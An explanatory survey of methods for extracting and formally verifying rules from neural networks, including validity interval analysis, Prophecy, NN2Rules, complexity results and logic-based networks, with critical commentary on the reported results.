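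*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's size that some very different ones must produce almost the same final scores. If the network's top-scoring answer is ahead by a clear margin, these small differences in score do not change the answer.

### Does it matter if many rule sets fit?

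Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses, including accepting many explanations as long as each predicts the network's behavior and helps people control it. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

This works only if the explanations make the same predictions. The two readings of the XOR units do so on every input. But in the two-unit network, the rule about h1 alone and the rule about h2 alone can make different predictions once h2 is no longer twice h1.

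Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, this still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit justifies rejecting a completely different one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which choosing the simplest circuit leaves a tie, but a stricter test resolves it. A network copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs A OR B. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does one containing only B, so the two are tied for simplest. But if the input is 1 and someone sets A to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of B, while the circuit with only A outputs 0. Changing one unit at a time therefore rules out both simple circuits and leaves the one that contains A and B.

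Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter tests of this kind, which would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also suggest combining several kinds of evidence, but acknowledge that these steps may still not produce a unique explanation.

A choice of rules is most dangerous when the person choosing has an interest in the result. Suppose the two-unit network approves loans, h1 reflects an applicant's income, and h2 reflects their neighborhood. If h2 is twice h1 in all the available data, the lender could show a regulator the income rule, which has 100% fidelity, and never mention neighborhood. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines a similar problem for circuits submitted as evidence. It contrasts its own circuits, which were not interchangeable, with those found by Bayat Makou and colleagues, which looked different but carried out the same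 computation, so choosing among them would be harmless. The study follows a design by Steegen and colleagues, in which researchers report the results of every defensible way of analyzing the data. For extracted rules, this would mean repeating the extraction with several reasonable thresholds and publishing all the rule sets, so that readers can see which conditions appear at only one threshold.

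## Can the rules be made exact?

Researchers measure fidelity on a sample of inputs, so rules that score 100% may still fail on an input nobody tried. One way to remove that doubt is to prove that a rule holds for a trained network on every possible input. Another is to build a network whose units are already logical rules, so they can be read off exactly.

### Proving a rule with ranges

Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, proved rules in 1994 with a method called validity interval analysis. It assumes that a rule is false and looks for a contradiction:

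1. Give every unit a range that its activation must lie in. The inputs get the ranges in the rule's condition, and the output gets the range that would break the rule.
2. Work forwards through the layers. The ranges in one layer limit how high or low the totals in the next layer can be, which may narrow the ranges there.
3. Work backwards. The ranges in one layer may also rule out some activations in the layer before it.
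4. Repeat until the ranges stop changing. If a range becomes empty, no input can break the rule, so the rule holds.

Steps 2 and 3 use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum within given limits.

We can prove the rule "IF h1 is at least 0.6 AND h2 is at least 1 THEN yes" for the two-unit network by contradiction. We assume that the network outputs "no", which means 2·h1 + h2 is at most 2. But the rule's conditions make that sum at least 2 × 0.6 + 1 = 2.2, so the assumption is false and the rule holds. If we drop the condition on h2, the lowest sum is only 1.2. Working backwards narrows h2 to between 0 and 0.8, and the ranges then stop changing without reaching a contradiction. This shorter rule is false, because the network outputs "no" when h1 is 0.6 and h2 is 0.5.

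The method can also fail to prove a true rule. Suppose a layer has three units whose activations are x, y and their average, with x and y between 0 and 1. The next unit adds the first two and subtracts twice the third, so its total is always 0. The method cannot prove that this total stays below 0.5, because it stores a separate range for each unit. These ranges allow the first two units to be at 1 while the third is at 0, even though no input produces that combination. Thrun acknowledges that handling each layer of weights separately makes the method too cautious.

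Thrun tested the method on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from its joint angles. Some combinations of angles would drive the arm into the table. To find rules, he started from a single random combination and gradually expanded it into ranges of angles, checking each wider version. One of the resulting rules classifies the arm as safe if the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. This rule covers 17.1% of all combinations.

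Later rules covered much less:

| Number of rules | Share of combinations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The border between safe and unsafe is curved, but each rule is a box with straight sides. As with the staircase for the two-unit network, filling the gaps near the border takes ever smaller boxes, and Thrun notes that no finite number of boxes would fill the gaps completely. The proofs also apply only to the network, not the arm. If the network mispredicts where the tip will be, an arm following a proved rule can still hit the table.

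### Proving patterns of on and off units

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method behind Prophecy. The method relies on the fact that once we know which units in a ReLU network are on, the rest of the calculation is just weighted sums.

For many inputs, the program records which units in a layer are on, then fits a decision tree that predicts the output from these on/off values. Each path through the tree is a rule that predicts an output from an AND of these values. The program discards any rule with an exception in the data and passes the others to a solver, which searches for an input that satisfies the AND but gives a different output. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the rule holds. If it finds one, the program adds conditions on more units in the layer and tries again.

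Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose first two units compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2). The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) each turn on both units, but the network puts them in different classes, so "both on" is not a valid rule. When the first unit is on and the second is off, the later layers receive only a positive multiple of x1 − x2, and the network always outputs class 1.

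Gopinath and colleagues' main case study was ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone whether to turn to avoid another aircraft. The network they chose has six hidden layers of 50 units and gives one of five pieces of advice, including "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary. Decision trees produced about 45,000 candidate rules, each based on the units of one layer. They describe a proof for one of these rules, a fifth-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" that matched 109,417 of their 384,221 recorded inputs. The proof held only after they fixed the states of 48 units in that layer.

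They also extracted more specific rules from this pattern by fixing every unit in the earlier layers. They proved all 3,600, taking about one minute each on average. But these are closer to proofs about individual cases than to general rules, because each has more than 200 conditions and the whole set seems to account for only 5,532 recorded inputs, or about 1.5 per rule.

To make the rules readable, Gopinath and colleagues used linear programming to find a box of inputs inside each region. In one box, the other aircraft is about 90° to one side, flying in the opposite direction, with its distance and both aircraft's speeds within certain limits. For every input in this box, the network's advice is "clear of conflict". An aircraft expert can check such a rule, and experts confirmed that some of the boxes revealed new and valid properties of the network. However, in all 20 boxes the paper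 lists for proved rules, the other aircraft's heading is fixed to within 0.01 radians, about half a degree.

The patterns were too long to explain anything to a person, but they were more useful for proving other claims. To prove that every input in some region leads to "clear of conflict", one can prove first that the region leads to the fifth-layer pattern, and then that the pattern leads to the output. For one safety property, this took seven minutes instead of 31. A direct proof of another had not finished after 12 hours. Gopinath and colleagues completed it in a few hours by splitting the work into many parallel checks.

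### What "proved" covers

The 2025 version of *Prophecy* allows any threshold, not only zero, and works with a newer solver. To prove a rule, the program finds the lowest and highest value of each input and activation among the recorded examples that satisfy it. The solver then checks the rule only within those ranges. An unusual input could satisfy the rule but fall outside them, and the proof would not cover it.

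If the solver finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the program shrinks the box, if necessary to a single example. The proof must then succeed, because the program has already computed the network's output for that example. Readers therefore need to know the size of the box to judge a proof.

The tool paper gives two examples from a network that recognizes handwritten digits. In one, the solver proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, without shrinking the box. The rule has 12 conditions on a layer of ten units, which appear to be the network's scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and puts upper limits on the others, all but one of them below 2,202.6. So the rule does little more than restate that the network chooses 5 when 5 has the highest score.

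The other rule, for the digit 2, is more informative but was harder to prove. It concerns the previous layer and has 15 on/off conditions. In 20 minutes, the solver proved that the network never classifies inputs in the box as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

The researchers also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to predict when it would confuse cars and trucks. They did not attempt a proof. Their rule for correct answers had no exceptions in the training images, but CLIP correctly classified only 67% of the test images that satisfied it. We calculate from the published figures that CLIP was right on 100 of all 149 test images, which is also 67%, so the rule was no better than picking test images at random. With 263,168 activations to choose from and about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that separate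 the training images by chance.

### Rules that match on every input

*NN2Rules* converts a whole ReLU network into rules that give the same output on every input. It requires every input feature to be a category, such as a color, so users first have to divide numbers like age into bins, which makes the number of possible inputs finite.

The paper's example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. It has two hidden units and outputs "ripe" when n1 + n2 is at least 1:

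- n1 = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)
- n2 = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

Each word stands for 1 if it applies to the tomato and 0 if it does not.

| Color | Size | n1 | n2 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | small | 0 | 0 | not ripe |
| red | medium or big | 1 | 1 | ripe |
| yellow | any | 0 | 0 | not ripe |

The exact rule is IF red AND (medium OR big) THEN "ripe". For larger networks, the algorithm stores a list of conditions for each unit instead of listing every input. It also stores the weighted sum that the unit computes under each condition, and combines these lists layer by layer. The activations remain real numbers until the final yes-or-no decision, so the algorithm doesn't lose information by thresholding hidden units.

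The researchers tested the method on four tasks, using networks with hidden layers of six and three units. For each task, they also made a shorter list of only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

| Task | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules in shorter list | Fidelity of shorter list | Its fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
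| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car quality | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For the car task, leaving out 19 of the 182 rules made the list disagree with the network on almost half of the test examples the network got wrong. The network was 96% accurate, so this figure is based on few errors and is imprecise, but it is a reason to be careful about discarding rules that seem never to apply.

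The lists are also longer than necessary. To combine conditions quickly, the algorithm always begins with the first feature, then adds the second, and so on. If size came first and the true rule were "IF red THEN ripe", the list would contain three rules, one for each size. Each would be correct, but a reader might conclude that size matters.

### How hard is it to check a rule?

Wurm proved in 2025 that checking a rule is co-NP-complete, both for ReLU networks and for Boolean networks, whose units output only 0 or 1. A problem is in co-NP if a "no" answer can always be confirmed quickly. Here, "no" means the rule has a counterexample. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in co-NP. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in a reasonable time.

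The proof for ReLU networks starts from 3SAT, a famous hard problem. A 3SAT formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations, as in (A OR B OR C) AND (NOT A OR NOT B OR C). The problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false makes the whole formula true. Wurm turns the formula into a network:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For an input a, one unit computes 2a − 1 and stands for A, and another computes 1 − 2a and stands for NOT A. Extra ReLU units keep both values between 0 and 1, so at most one of the two is above 0.
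2. For each clause, a unit adds up the values of its three parts, with a maximum of 1.
3. The output unit adds up the clause units and subtracts the number of clauses minus one. The output is 1 if every clause unit is at 1, and lower otherwise.

A counterexample to the rule "IF every input is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1" would be a set of inputs that brings every clause unit to 1. Such inputs give true and false values that satisfy the formula. In the example, setting A to 1 and B and C to 0 gives an output of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the rule is false. A quick method for checking any rule about any network would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

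This result is about the worst case, and trained networks do not usually encode 3SAT problems. The solver that Gopinath and colleagues used proved thousands of rules at a minute each, although it failed to finish others within 12 hours. The theorem means that nobody can guarantee in advance that a check will finish, and that faster computers won't remove the problem in general.

How hard a rule is to prove also depends on the rule itself. If it fixes the state of every unit, the network reduces to weighted sums, and linear programming can check the rule quickly. Each unit the rule leaves open can be on or off, so 30 open units allow up to about a billion cases, though a good solver skips most of them. Short rules are easier to read but tend to be harder to prove, because they leave more units open.

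Disproving a rule can be much easier than proving it, because running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample. So it makes sense to search for counterexamples before attempting a proof.

Wurm also proved that no finite set of ordinary IF-THEN rules can determine a ReLU network's numerical output everywhere, unless the network gives the same output for every input. For example, the rule "IF x is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is between 0 and 1" fits both a network that outputs x and one that outputs 0 until x reaches 0.5 and then rises to 1. More rules would narrow the possibilities but never leave only one. Finite rules can still exactly capture some yes-or-no decisions, such as the threshold on 2·h1 + h2 in the two-unit network.

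### Networks made of logical units

In a Łukasiewicz network, each unit can be a logical operation from the start. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses a logic in which a statement can be partly true, with a value anywhere from 0 to 1. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then replaces totals below 0 with 0 and totals above 1 with 1. If the weights are −1, 0 or 1 and the bias is a suitable whole number, the unit is exactly one operation of this logic:

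| Total before the limits | Operation |
|---|---|
| x + y − 1 | x AND y |
| x + y | x OR y |
| 1 − x | NOT x |
| x − y | x AND NOT y |

These are exact for all values between 0 and 1, so no threshold is needed. Some units with whole-number weights are more complicated. A unit with the total x + y + z − 1 computes 2-of-{x, y, z} when its inputs are 0 or 1, which is neither a plain AND nor a plain OR. Leandro's program approximates such units with combinations of simpler ones.

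The main difficulty is making the weights whole numbers without ruining the network. Leandro compared three training methods on six small benchmarks, with ten trials each. Two of the methods always reached whole numbers, and the third did in 39 of 60 trials. Accuracy was poor, with the best average for each task between 60% and 71%. For heart disease it was 60.7%, which is what a program would get by calling all 61 test patients healthy. For mushrooms it was 66.8%, although the short rule that Liu and colleagues extracted from an ordinary network was 99.7% accurate on its training data. Leandro does not test an ordinary network on the same tasks, so we can't easily tell how much of the inaccuracy comes from the whole-number weights.

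Only one trial produced a formula that needed no approximation. The task was an artificial one called MONK-3, and the formula was "NOT (body shape OR jacket color)", where each term stands for one particular shape or color. The formula exactly describes the network, but it was only 97.2% accurate because the network had learned only part of the correct rule. The missing part concerns figures with a green jacket and a sword, and leaving it out causes errors on exactly 12 of the 432 test examples, or 2.8%. Leandro attributes the errors to noise in the data, but in the standard version of MONK-3, only the training examples contain noise.

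Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease that uses five of 22 features and was 85% accurate. It predicts disease unless one of two groups of healthy signs is present, such as low blood pressure, a normal exercise test and no narrowed blood vessels. This training method averaged 60.0% accuracy, with no variation across ten trials, so the formula presumably comes from a separate run.

Even a short formula in this logic can mislead people who read AND in the usual way. If three signs are each 0.7 true, joining them with AND gives 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 − 2 = 0.1. A patient for whom each sign is mostly true would barely count as having all three.

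Binarized networks restrict weights and activations to two values, usually −1 and 1, so no unit can be partly true and each one is an M-of-N rule. Sagiv, Walsh and their colleagues translated such a network into an exact logical formula and checked its properties with SAT solvers, programs that search for ways to make a formula true. Logic-gate networks learn logical operations directly. Each unit takes two binary inputs, and training chooses one of the 16 possible operations for it. Both kinds of network are exact by design, but a circuit with thousands of gates is no easier to read than the same number of weights.

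### Compiling rules back into a network

In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie combine the two routes. They train an ordinary network, fit a decision tree to its outputs, turn the tree into rules, and build a new network that can only apply those rules. This method is pedagogical because it doesn't use the original network's hidden units. Alsowail and colleagues then remove rules that contribute little and rebuild the rule-based network.

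| Task | Original network | All rules | Selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% accurate | 89% (14 rules) | 92% (4 rules) |
| Diabetes | 77% accurate | 72% (31 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

A loss of two to four percentage points may be acceptable in return for four or eight rules that a doctor can check. Alsowail and colleagues sometimes call the translation exact, but they explain that this applies only to the step from the tree to the rules. The tree approximates the original network. They selected the final rules by how much each contributes to the new network's predictions, not by how well the rules match the original network, and their final results do not include fidelity. The rules are an exact account of only the new network, which is enough for a hospital that uses the new network and retires the old one.

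### Do thousands of exact rules explain anything?

Thrun doubted that every network has a set of rules that is both accurate and compact, and suggested that neural networks may be their own best description. Results on the adult income task support his view. NN2Rules converted a network with only about 280 weights and biases into 12,802 rules. Memorizing every distinct training example with the answer "yes" would take 1,793 rules, though these would not cover new inputs.

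A long list of rules can still be useful for a single decision. Each rule has at most nine conditions, one for each feature, so a person could look up the rule that applies to them and be certain that it matches the network. However, the rule may include features that made no difference, because the algorithm adds features in a fixed order.

A computer could also search the list to find out, for example, whether changing only someone's native country ever changes the prediction. But with 108,864 possible inputs, it could also find this out by running the network on all of them. Exact rules have a clearer advantage when there are too many inputs to try, but that is also when the proofs are most likely to run out of time and the lists are likely to be longest.

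Exact rules from input to output also do not show how the network reaches its answers. A proof about a pattern of hidden units depends on the particular network, but it shows only that the pattern guarantees the output. The network may give the same output for many inputs that don't produce that pattern.
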